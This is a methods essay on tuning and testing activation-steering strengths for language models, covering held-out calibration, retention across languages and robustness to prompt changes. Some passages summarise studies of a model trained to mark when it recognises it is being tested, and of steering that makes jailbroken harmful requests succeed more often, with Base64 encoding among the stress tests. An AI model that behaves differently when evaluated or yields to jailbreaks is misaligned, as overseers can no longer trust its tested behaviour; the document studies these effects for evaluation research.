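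### AxBench: five instructions to choose, five to score

For steering, Wu and colleagues use the same split as the "fair" scores of Bao and colleagues. They choose the strength on five of a concept's ten instructions and compute the score on the other five. They score prompting and fine-tuning, which have no strength to choose, directly on the second five.

Five instructions give only a rough score for any one concept. If that score has a standard error of 0.4 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, an apparently good result could easily be luck. Averaging over 500 concepts reduces the standard error to about 0.02. The choice of strength also doesn't bias the average upward, because the scoring instructions weren't used to make it.

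Averaging over many concepts does not correct poorly chosen strengths. Suppose a concept has two candidate strengths, with true success rates of 60% and 40%, and the researcher compares them on five yes-or-no answers each. If the answers are independent and the researcher breaks ties at random, they pick the worse strength 27% of the time, and the true rate at the chosen strength averages 55%. Over 500 such concepts, the benchmark average would be a precise estimate of that 55%. This is a fair score for steering tuned on five prompts, but it is 5 points below the method's success rate at the better strength.

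Prompting has no such handicap, which matters when the scores are close. With Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, prompting scored 0.698 and the best activation steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns its direction from labelled examples, scored 0.633. An improvement of about 10% would close that gap, and better tuning might provide it. In the experiments of Bao and colleagues, choosing the strength on all the test instructions raised scores by 17% to 20%. Some of that rise was optimistic bias, so better tuning could add at most that much. With Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, prompting scored 1.075 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, a gap too large for any plausible improvement in tuning to close.

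Wu and colleagues also use evaluation data in two less obvious ways. They multiply each candidate strength by the largest activation that the concept produces in the concept-detection data. This does not leak the steering results, since those data contain no steered answers. They also tune the training settings of several methods on ten of the 500 concepts. Even if the tuning raised the score of each of those ten by 0.5, the overall average would rise by only 0.01.

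### Cross-validation with 20 instructions

Jørgensen and Hansen, in *Steering LLMs?*, use their prompts more efficiently. They have 20 instructions and 20 strengths for each feature, and they apply four-fold cross-validation by dividing the instructions into four groups of five. They choose the strength using three groups and score it on the fourth, rotating until each group has been used once for scoring. They repeat this procedure ten times with new random groups.

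The steering scores therefore come from instructions that the researcher did not use to choose the strength, so they are not inflated like a best-of-20 score. Choosing on 15 instructions is also more reliable than choosing on five. In the example with true rates of 60% and 40%, the researcher would pick the worse strength about 13% of the time with 15 instructions, compared with 27% with five. Every instruction still contributes to the score, and the extra splits need no new answers from the model.

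The ten repeats only average out chance differences in how the instructions are grouped. They add no new instructions, so the 40 scores still have the sampling error of 20 instructions. The result also describes a tuning procedure rather than one fixed setting, because the 40 choices may produce several different strengths. The prompting score is fair too, but any remaining mistakes in choosing strengths lower only the steering score.

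Jørgensen and Hansen justify choosing strengths individually partly by saying that AxBench uses one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose a strength for each concept in AxBench. Individual strengths therefore cannot explain why Jørgensen and Hansen report better results for sparse autoencoder features. Their comparison suggests that the tuning design mattered little. When they used their design to score 100 random features with the standard labels, the results were close to those of AxBench. The results improved when they selected and labelled the features with their new method.

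Cross-validating the strength does not cover that method's own settings. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted these by hand over several rounds, checking each time how well the steered answers showed the labelled concept. They used only layer 32 and text from seven of eleven online forums. The cleanest test therefore uses layer 17 and the other four forums, which cover chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics.

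### Choosing strengths on otherwise unused prompts

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) had enough data to reserve whole sets of prompts for tuning. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises that it is being tested. They then steered the model towards treating prompts either as tests or as ordinary use, and counted how often the sign appeared.

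For each direction of steering, they first compared five vectors at eleven ranges of layers and three strengths, then tried finer steps in strength with the best vector. To steer towards testing, they chose the setting on 195 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot requests, that they used for nothing else. To steer towards ordinary use, they made the final choice on 500 questions from StrategyQA, a reasoning test that is not among the 16 datasets in their results. Neither strength was therefore chosen on the prompts used to measure the reported effects. However, StrategyQA was in the model's training data, which may make the model unusually responsive on those questions.

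| Steering direction | Prompts | Sign without steering | Sign with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards testing | WildChat, 195 for tuning | 4.4% | 31.8% |
| Towards testing | WildChat, 2,000 for results | 14.8% | 37.5% |
| Towards ordinary use | StrategyQA, 500 for tuning | 98.1% | 46.6% |
| Towards ordinary use | TruthfulQA, results | 99.9% | 79.1% |
| Towards ordinary use | MMLU, results | 99.7% | 90.6% |

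On WildChat, steering added 27 points on the tuning prompts and 23 on the held-out prompts. The gain on 195 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance, selection or both could explain the 4-point difference. The unsteered rates differ by 10 points, which is too much to be chance, so the two sets of prompts are probably not random samples of the same kind of request.

Steering in the other direction lowered the rate by 52 points on StrategyQA, 21 on TruthfulQA and 9 on MMLU. Selection cannot explain a gap this large, because the rate on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. The effect seems to depend on the kind of question, which testing the frozen setting on more StrategyQA questions would not have shown.

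Donnelly and colleagues also looked at StrategyQA accuracy when they chose this strength, 12% of the typical activation size. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points at 12%, but by 1.2 points at 11% and 4.0 points at 13%. The standard error is about 2 points, so the small drop at 12% is probably partly luck, and the real loss may be closer to 2 or 3 points.

### Setting the strength without looking at the behaviour

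Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, never use the behaviour to set the strength. They steer the model on neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the behaviour, and adjust the strength until the model's predictions have changed by a fixed amount. They measure the change by the KL divergence. If the unsteered model gives the next token t a probability p(t) and the steered model gives it q(t), then

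KL = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if the two models predict the same thing, and it grows as their predictions move apart. Luo and colleagues average it over neutral prompts, using 16 tokens of text for each, and accept strengths that give a value between 0.09 and 0.11. For scale, steering that moves a choice between two tokens from 50–50 to about 71–29 has a KL divergence of 0.1.

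Since the behavioural prompts don't influence the choice of strength, the researcher can use all of them as test prompts. Tuning therefore doesn't inflate the measured effect, and the ordinary error bar applies. As further safeguards, Luo and colleagues wrote down their tests and pass marks before seeing the results, kept a reserve set of prompts sealed, and ruled out retuning to change a verdict.

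The method equalises the disturbance to the model but not the behaviour. For small strengths, Luo and colleagues give the approximations

KL ≈ ½α² × vᵀFv

effect ≈ √(2 × KL) × vᵀg / √(vᵀFv)

Here g is the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest, and the matrix F describes how much a push in each direction changes the model's predictions. Fixing the KL divergence fixes the first factor in the effect. The rest of the effect depends on how much of the push goes towards the behaviour, which differs between vectors.

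Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B with 960 random directions, all at nearly the same KL divergence, and scored its preference for the non-sycophantic answer to 128 questions. Their own steering vector raised the score by 4.2. Random directions almost unrelated to that vector raised the score by about 1.2, and those pointing mostly the opposite way lowered the score by 3.4 on average.

Matching steering strengths by KL divergence suits a test of whether a vector does more than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size. It is not enough for an iso-effect comparison, because two methods at a KL divergence of 0.1 might show the behaviour 30% and 60% of the time, and their capability losses would then not be comparable. Matching the effects requires behaviour scores, and therefore separate prompts for calibration and testing.

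### A procedure for 40 prompts

In the running example, a researcher compares method A, tuned at one layer, with method B, tuned at five. Suppose the researcher now has 40 prompts, four from each of ten templates, and a target of 50%.

1. Write down the target, the grid of strengths, the interpolation rule and the scoring rule before running anything.
2. Assign five templates at random to each half, so that each half has 20 prompts.
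3. Calibrate on the first half. For A, interpolate to 50%. For B, do the same at all five layers and keep the layer with the smallest loss of accuracy.
4. Freeze both settings and run them once on the second half.
5. Measure capability at the frozen settings on questions that did not help choose B's layer.
6. Swap the halves and repeat steps 3 to 5.
7. Average the two effects for each method, and report them separately as well.

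The results might look like this. The intervals assume a correlation of 0.28 within templates, as before.

| Method | Second half, calibrated on first | First half, calibrated on second | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 50% | 29% to 71% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 37.5% | 17% to 58% |

A table based on the calibration prompts would have listed both methods at 50%. The held-out results show that B probably falls short, but 40 prompts are too few to confirm it. To test the difference, the researcher should subtract B's result from A's on each prompt and calculate a standard error for these differences that accounts for the templates. Miller recommends paired differences because they remove the chance variation that both methods share. If the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 10.5 points.

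A's average of exactly 50% is weaker evidence than it seems, because swapping the halves and averaging brings a method tuned only by interpolation back to its target almost automatically. Suppose the target is τ and the halves have sampling errors ε₁ and ε₂ that are the same at every strength. The first measurement is then τ − ε₁ + ε₂ and the second is τ − ε₂ + ε₁, so their average is always τ. The two separate results are more informative, because the gap between them shows how much the halves differ by chance.

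B's shortfall does not cancel in this way, because it comes from choosing whichever of five layers needed the least strength. Any luck that helped a layer get chosen on the first half does not carry over to the second. The same holds after the swap, so the average for B stays near its true value of about 37%. Swapping is therefore useful for exposing errors from selection or early stopping. To test whether an interpolated strength gives 50%, the researcher should look at only one direction of the swap or use a third set of prompts.

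### How many test prompts are enough

A researcher who wants a standard error of 3 points at a rate of 50% needs

n = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 280

independent test prompts. That still gives a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. With four prompts per template and a correlation of 0.28, the number rises to about 510, so it is better to write more templates than more prompts for each.

If prompts are scarce, sampling several answers per prompt can reduce the number needed. In Miller's even-spread example, four answers per prompt halve the variance, so 140 prompts would be enough instead of 280, although the model would have to produce twice as many answers (560). At least about 93 prompts would still be needed, however many answers the model gave to each.

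The researcher may care more about detecting a difference between two methods' rates than about either rate. The *evalci* library calculates how many prompts a comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. By the same standard formula, detecting a difference between 50% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level takes about 380 prompts per method if each method is tested on different prompts. If both methods are tested on the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 190 prompts are enough.

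### What to do after a mismatch

In the first direction of the example, B showed the behaviour on only 8 of the 20 test prompts. If the researcher raises B's strength until it reaches 10, the new strength α′ satisfies E(α′) + ε₂ = τ, so the true effect is τ − ε₂. The researcher has then used the test prompts for calibration, and the 50% rate on them is again an input the researcher chose.

Retuning can even make the match worse. If the second half is 6 points too hard, B's measured 40% corresponds to a true effect of 46%. Raising the measured rate to 50% makes the match look perfect in the table, but it raises the true effect to about 56%, so B goes from 4 points below the target to 6 points above it.

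Retuning a method only when it falls short biases its strength upward, because the researcher always ends up with the higher of the two strengths that reach 50% on the first and second halves. For a method tuned by interpolation at one layer, with 20 independent prompts in each half, the true effect averages about 56%. If each extra point of behaviour lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, the method appears to lose 1.3 points more accuracy than it would at 50%.

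The researcher can instead report the mismatch and leave the setting unchanged, as Raj did. If a closer match is essential, the researcher can calibrate again on all 40 prompts, which reduces the standard error, and then test on new prompts. These can come from a sealed reserve like that of Luo and colleagues, but the reserve can serve as a fresh test only once.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the cost comparison

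A mismatch does not make the capability measurements useless. If Ĉ is a method's measured cost, Ê its effect on the test prompts, and s the extra accuracy it loses per extra point of behaviour, its estimated cost at the target is

C = Ĉ + s × (τ − Ê)

In the example, suppose B's measured degradation is 7.5 points at an effect of 37.5%, and s is 0.2. Its estimated degradation at 50% is 7.5 + 0.2 × 12.5, or 10 points, the same as A's. B's apparent 2.5-point advantage came entirely from its weaker effect.

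The corrected cost inherits the error of the effect. If the two measurements have independent errors,

standard error of C = √(SE_cost² + s² × SE_effect²)

With a standard error of 3 points for the cost and 10.4 for the effect, the result is about 3.7 points. If s were 0.4, as it might be near the top of a response curve, the result would be about 5.1. This correction is as sensitive to luck in the test prompts as retuning would be, but with the correction, the table still shows the effects the methods achieved, and the interval around the cost includes the uncertainty in the match.

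The researcher also has to estimate s, for example from the effects and mathematics performance at neighbouring strengths. The formula leaves out the error in that estimate and works badly where the curve of mathematics performance against strength bends sharply. A bootstrap can address both problems. Each round redraws the templates within each half and the mathematics questions, then repeats the whole calculation, including the choice of strength and layer. Redrawing within each half keeps copies of one template from landing on both sides of the split. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but appropriate for complicated estimates like this one.

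More test prompts help only up to a point. With 280 independent prompts and s at 0.2, the matching error raises the standard error of the drop in mathematics score only from 3 points to 3.1. Beyond that, extra mathematics questions would help more.

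## Whether the effect carries over to other kinds of prompts

A test on held-out prompts of the same kind shows whether tuning inflated the steering effect. It doesn't show what happens when users write in another language, ask a question as part of a role-play, or request an essay instead of a choice between two answers. Researchers have to test those prompts separately, with the steering strength unchanged. If the effect is smaller there, the cause could be the new kind of prompt or an inflated original measurement.

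### Three measurements at one strength

Let E_old(α) be the true response curve on the kind of prompt used for calibration, and E_new(α) the curve on another kind. If the researcher compares the calibration result with the effect on the new kind, the gap is

Ê_old(α̂) − E_new(α̂) = [Ê_old(α̂) − E_old(α̂)] + [E_old(α̂) − E_new(α̂)]

The first bracket is the error from measuring the effect on the calibration prompts. The second is the real difference between the two kinds of prompt. Both contain E_old(α̂), the effect on held-out prompts of the old kind, so separating them requires measuring it.

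Suppose a researcher tunes a steering method to a 50% effect on the calibration prompts, then measures 30% on prompts in another format. If the effect on held-out prompts in the original format is 32%, the method works almost equally well in both formats. Most of the drop then comes from luck with the calibration prompts, and using more of them would help. If the held-out effect is 49%, the change of format explains nearly all of the drop, and more calibration prompts would do little. This comparison is only as precise as the held-out measurement, which has a standard error of about 10 points with 20 prompts.

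The unsteered model may also behave differently on the two kinds of prompt. If steering raises the rate of a behaviour from 10% to 50% on the old kind and from 25% to 50% on the new kind, the steered rate is the same, but the gain is 40 points on the old kind and only 25 on the new. To measure the gain, the researcher has to run the unsteered model on both kinds as well.

When Donnelly and colleagues steered their model towards treating prompts as ordinary use, they didn't measure the effect on new questions of the same kind as the tuning questions. The effect was weaker on the test questions, and we can safely attribute this to the kind of question only because they tuned on 500 questions. If they had tuned on 20, much of the gap could have been luck.

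In an early broad test of transfer, Tan and colleagues built vectors for 40 datasets under one prompt setting and applied them under another, with added instructions to show more or less of the behaviour. They tested seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 rather than choosing one, fitted a straight line to the response curve, and used its slope as the measure of steerability. The slopes before and after the change of prompt had a rank correlation of 0.89 for a Llama 2 model and 0.69 for a Qwen model. The slopes were lower on average after the change, especially for Qwen.

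As with Raj's results, the rank correlation is little guide to how much of the effect carries over, and a slope across seven strengths can't show what happens at a particular strength. But Tan and colleagues found that vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, so a difference in its behaviour is a warning sign that is easy to check. The relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and the transfer). It is also inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards things it does not normally do.

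### Retention across languages

Later studies express transfer as retention, which is the gain on the new kind of prompt divided by the gain on the old kind. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, whose evaluation suite is called SteerScope, measures retention for 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. English is the old kind, and Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish are the new ones. If G is the gain over the unsteered model in the same language, then

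retention = average G in the four other languages / G in English

The score used to calculate G is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. It runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any rating is 0. For most methods, the test covers 50 concepts with the same 20 instructions in every language.

The optimism that the paper acknowledges in choosing strengths on its full English evaluation set would make retention look worse. Suppose a method's true English gain is 0.40, tuning inflates it to 0.45, and the gain elsewhere is 0.30. True retention is 0.30/0.40, or 75%, but the reported figure is 0.30/0.45, or 67%. In general, if the inflation is b,

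reported retention = true retention × G / (G + b)

So leakage flatters a tuned method when the table lists effects and penalises it when the table lists retention. Prompting escapes both distortions.

The inflation in SteerScope is probably small. SteerScope chooses the strength using 500 concepts with ten prompts each. If we treat those 5,000 answers as independent, the best average would be too high by only about 0.02, even if 14 strengths were equally good and all their errors were independent. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model.

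| Method | Gain in English | Average gain in other languages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.84 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt naming the concept | 0.60 | 0.59 | 98% |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 92% |
| RePS (vector trained on preferences) | 0.63 | 0.36 | 57% |
| HyperSteer (network that generates vectors) | 0.58 | 0.34 | 57% |
| DiffMean (difference of averages) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 46% |
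| FLAS (network that moves activations in steps) | 0.62 | 0.26 | 43% |

If tuning and measuring on the same prompts had inflated each English gain by 0.02, correcting for this would raise retention from 43% to 44% for FLAS and from 46% to 51% for DiffMean, whose gain is smaller. This would explain only a small part of the loss, so most of it must come from the change of language.

With a small calibration set, the distortion could be much larger. Suppose a researcher uses 20 prompts to raise a behaviour from a known 10% to a measured 50%, and the method truly keeps 75% of its gain on another kind of prompt. The measured gain of 40 points has a standard error of about 11. If the researcher divides the gain on the new kind by those 40 points, the reported retention will fall outside the range from 54% to 96% about one time in three, even if the gain on the new kind is measured perfectly.

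Retention was generally higher on the larger model, ranging from 61% to 123% among the 15 methods with an English gain of at least 0.1. The paper does not calculate retention below that cutoff because dividing by a tiny gain is unstable. The cutoff introduces a slight bias, because a method near 0.1 is more likely to pass if chance has raised its English gain, which also lowers its retention. Retention also does not measure how useful a method is. A linear probe had the highest retention, 123%, but gained only 0.26 in the other languages, compared with 0.98 for the prompt written by a language model.

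On the smaller model, HyperSteer and FLAS lost score for different reasons. HyperSteer raised the concept rating by 0.79 in English and 0.80 in other languages, so the intended effect carried over completely. But its damage to instruction relevance more than doubled, from 0.34 to 0.72, and its damage to fluency nearly tripled, from 0.16 to 0.45. FLAS lost more than half of its concept gain, which fell from 1.06 to 0.47. Their retention scores differ by only 15 points, which understates the difference for a researcher who only wants the concept to appear.

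### Roles, templates and encodings

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, were more careful with their calibration data. They set aside a calibration split from each of several datasets and kept all test prompts out of these splits. For each candidate strength, they measured the average probability of the target answer on every split and took a fixed quantile of those averages, then chose the strength with the highest quantile. With a low quantile, for example, a strength that scores 0.7 on every dataset beats one that scores 0.9 on most and 0.4 on the rest. When several strengths nearly tied, they preferred one on a flat stretch of the response curve to an isolated peak.

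They then kept the strength fixed and changed the prompts. One change added a message telling the model that an AI governance body was evaluating it. Another relabelled the answers (A) and (B) as (1) and (2). A third encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The table summarises results for 16 combinations of two behaviours (hallucination and refusal), two steering methods and four models.

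| Change to the prompt | Average change in score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation role | −1 point | −15 to +13 |
| Answer labels | −2 points | −15 to +4 |
| Base64 | −20 points | −35 to 0 |

The scores before the change come from held-out prompts, so calibration leakage cannot explain the drops. The averages for the first two changes combine large increases with large decreases. On Llama-2-13B, for instance, the evaluation role raised refusal by 11 points under one method and 13 under the other. The role message might have made the unsteered model refuse more too, in which case the steering effect did not grow.

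The benchmark's retention measure can't resolve this because it divides the steered model's score on changed prompts by its score on ordinary ones, without subtracting the unsteered model's score from either. A vector with no effect would have 100% retention if the unsteered model scored the same on both kinds of prompts.

This affects the benchmark's verdicts on robustness. Ding and colleagues count a method as robust if its score under every change to the prompts is at least 0.80 times its score on ordinary prompts. For refusal, Base64 gave the lowest ratio in all eight combinations of model and method, with scores between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give. Only contrastive activation addition on Gemma-7B passed, with a ratio of 0.48/0.58, or 0.83. It passed because its score on ordinary prompts was the lowest of the eight. The same method on Llama-2-7B fell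 from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed with a ratio of 0.66, even though its score under Base64 was slightly higher.

### From multiple choice to free-form answers

Raj had already taken the middle measurement, on held-out questions. His average gain there was almost the same as on the calibration questions, so tuning should account for little of any further loss. He tested the settings chosen under the 3-point accuracy limit on three kinds of shift.

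For sycophancy, he built one vector from questions about language-technology research and another from questions about politics, then tested each on both subjects. Sycophancy on the new subject moved the intended way in 14 of 16 combinations of model, subject and steering direction, and the confidence interval excluded zero in nine. A different but overlapping set of nine combinations had a clear gain on the original subject, and the median retention in that set was 46.5%.

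Retention varies widely around the median. In those nine cases, retention calculated from the rounded gains ranges from about −70%, where steering moved the new subject the wrong way, to more than 250%. Requiring a clear gain on the original subject may lower the ratio a little, because lucky original gains are more likely to qualify. Raj rebuilt the vectors for each subject, but the layers and strengths came from calibration questions that mixed the two subjects. The "new" subject had therefore already influenced the strength, so this is not a pure test of a fixed setting.

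Some of the spread comes from the definition of retention. In Llama 3.1, steering against sycophancy produced these gains at a single layer and strength:

| Vector built from | Tested on research questions | Tested on political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| Political questions | 0.085 | 0.032 |

By the usual ratio, the research vector transfers poorly (0.070/0.264, or 27%) and the political vector very well (0.085/0.032, or 266%). But both vectors work better on research questions, so part of each ratio reflects how easy the tested topic is to steer. Tan and colleagues instead divide by the steerability that a vector built for the new prompts achieves on them. This gives 0.070/0.032, or 219%, for the research vector and 0.085/0.264, or 32%, for the political one, which reverses the ranking. Users can use the usual ratio to see how much the effect will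 change, and researchers can use the second to see whether a new vector would do better.

The hallucination test is cleaner because Raj kept the vector, layer and strength unchanged. On 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, steering shifted results the intended way in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. The gains ranged from 0.035 to 0.092, and all seven confidence intervals excluded zero. The exception was steering Qwen2.5 away from hallucination.

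The effect carried over less consistently to free-form answers. Raj gave each model 24 open questions per behaviour, and another language model rated the answers from 0 to 4 without information about the steering condition.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

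Steering could both raise and lower sycophancy. It could weaken refusal but not strengthen it, and steering hallucination in either direction made the answers slightly worse. These shifts can't be turned into a retention percentage, because the multiple-choice gain is a change in probability and the free-form gain is a change in a judge's rating.

Some answers were still unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens, so Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of three answers. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, which lost seven of 24 sets when steered away from refusal and five of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Removing whole sets keeps the comparison paired, but it also leaves this side effect of steering out of the ratings. A two-choice test couldn't have revealed it, because the model doesn't write an answer.

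### Methods matched on one kind of prompt

Methods with matched effects on one set of prompts can have different effects on another. In SteerScope's results for the smaller model, the English gains were between 0.60 and 0.63 for the fixed prompt, RePS and FLAS, close enough that a researcher could reasonably have called them matched. In the other languages, their gains were 0.59, 0.36 and 0.26 respectively.

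In a clearer example from *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to reduce over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They chose the strength that maximised compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones on validation prompts. They then tested on new requests from the same source, PHTest, and on the hard part of another collection, ORBench. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with steering effects as changes in percentage points. A model trained to detect harmful content measured safety.

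| Method | Compliance, PHTest | Compliance, ORBench | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (level) | 84% | 43% | 97% | 55% |
| DiffMean | +8 | +15 | −4 | −28 |
| LinearProbe | +10 | +32 | −10 | −30 |
| PartialOR | +9 | +57 | −3 | −25 |

The three methods are within 2 points of each other on PHTest, but on ORBench the largest gain is almost four times the smallest. With 500 test requests in each set, chance cannot explain that difference. A ceiling effect probably explains part of it, because the unsteered model already complied with 84% of the PHTest requests, leaving room for only 16 more points. Methods of very different strength can have similar scores when they are all close to the maximum, so a target in the middle of the response curve is a better test.

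The mismatch changes how to interpret the safety losses. On PHTest, LinearProbe seems a poor choice next to DiffMean because it loses 6 more points of safety to gain 2 more points of compliance. On ORBench, it gains more than twice as much compliance as DiffMean, so a fair comparison would require raising DiffMean's strength first.

The side effects of steering can also depend on the kind of prompt. These methods reduced safety by 3 to 10 points on ordinary harmful requests, but by 25 to 30 points when Goyal and Daumé preceded the requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They suggest that this happens because jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model comply with harmless requests also affects jailbroken ones. They report a similar pattern when steering models to rely on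 supplied documents, which also made the models easier to mislead with irrelevant documents.

A mismatch does not always overturn a conclusion. Ding and colleagues compared two methods on Llama-2-7B, and both had a refusal score of 0.77 on ordinary prompts. Under the evaluation role, contrastive activation addition scored 0.80 and the other method, ITI, scored 0.72. The accuracies on these tests are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions each, so some of that gap may be chance. But contrastive activation addition already had the advantage on general benchmarks, where it lost no accuracy and ITI lost 11 points, so the mismatch only strengthens the case for it.

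### Freeze the strength or match again

If methods that were tuned to equal effects differ in effect on new prompts, the researcher can report them at their original strengths or tune them to equal effects again. The two approaches can give opposite rankings.

In a hypothetical example, methods A and B both start from an unsteered rate of zero, and at a strength of 10 each produces the behaviour on 50% of ordinary prompts. A lowers mathematics accuracy by 10 points and B lowers it by 8, so B achieves the same effect with less loss of accuracy. On role-play prompts at the same strength, A still reaches 50%, but B reaches only 30% because it gains 3 points per unit of strength instead of 5. If B's effect and accuracy loss both grow in proportion to strength, B needs a strength of 16.7 to reach 50% on role-play prompts, which lowers mathematics accuracy by 13.3 points.

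| Comparison | A's effect | A's cost | B's effect | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 50% | 10 points | 50% | 8 points |
| Role-play prompts, frozen | 50% | 10 points | 30% | 8 points |
| Role-play prompts, rematched | 50% | 10 points | 50% | 13.3 points |

The loss in mathematics accuracy is the same in the first two rows because neither the strength nor the mathematics questions have changed. Only the amount of behaviour that accompanies this loss has changed. The researcher therefore can't correct for the mismatch by using the old slope of accuracy loss against behaviour. On ordinary prompts, B loses 0.16 points of accuracy per point of behaviour, which would predict a loss of 11.2 points at 50%. On role-play prompts, the slope is 0.27 and the true loss is 13.3 points.

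The argument for freezing the strength is that it tests the setting people would use. A deployed model receives all kinds of prompts, and its operator usually can't choose a new strength for each one. Ding and colleagues freeze their strengths for this reason. Retuning would also hide the fragility that a shift test is meant to find. Goyal and Daumé consider tuning the vector or the strength on jailbreaks, and warn that the result may not hold for new attacks.

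But comparing methods at frozen strengths can penalise a method just for needing a different strength. With HyperSteer, the model expressed concepts as well in other languages as in English, but its text was worse in the other languages, so a lower strength might have given a better overall score there. SteerScope's cross-language test used only one strength per method, so we can't tell from its retention scores whether HyperSteer's trade-off between concept and quality is worse in Korean or the strength was just too high. Someone building a product only for Korean speakers would tune the strength in Korean and want to compare the methods after that.

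To rematch the methods, the researcher needs calibration prompts of the new kind that are separate from the new test prompts. If the researcher retunes each method on the prompts used for the final score, every method that can reach the old effect will show 100% retention, for the same reason that both methods in the earlier example showed exactly 50%. Some methods may not reach the old effect at any strength. For example, if the steered model can only guess at Base64 questions, stronger steering may not help.

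A full test therefore uses a calibration set and a test set for each kind of prompt, old and new. If there are too few new prompts for two sets, it is better to use them all for testing and report both the effects and the side effects at the strengths already set on the old calibration prompts. These are still the results a user would get at those strengths. Matching the strengths again on a handful of new prompts would bring back the matching error that the held-out test was meant to remove.
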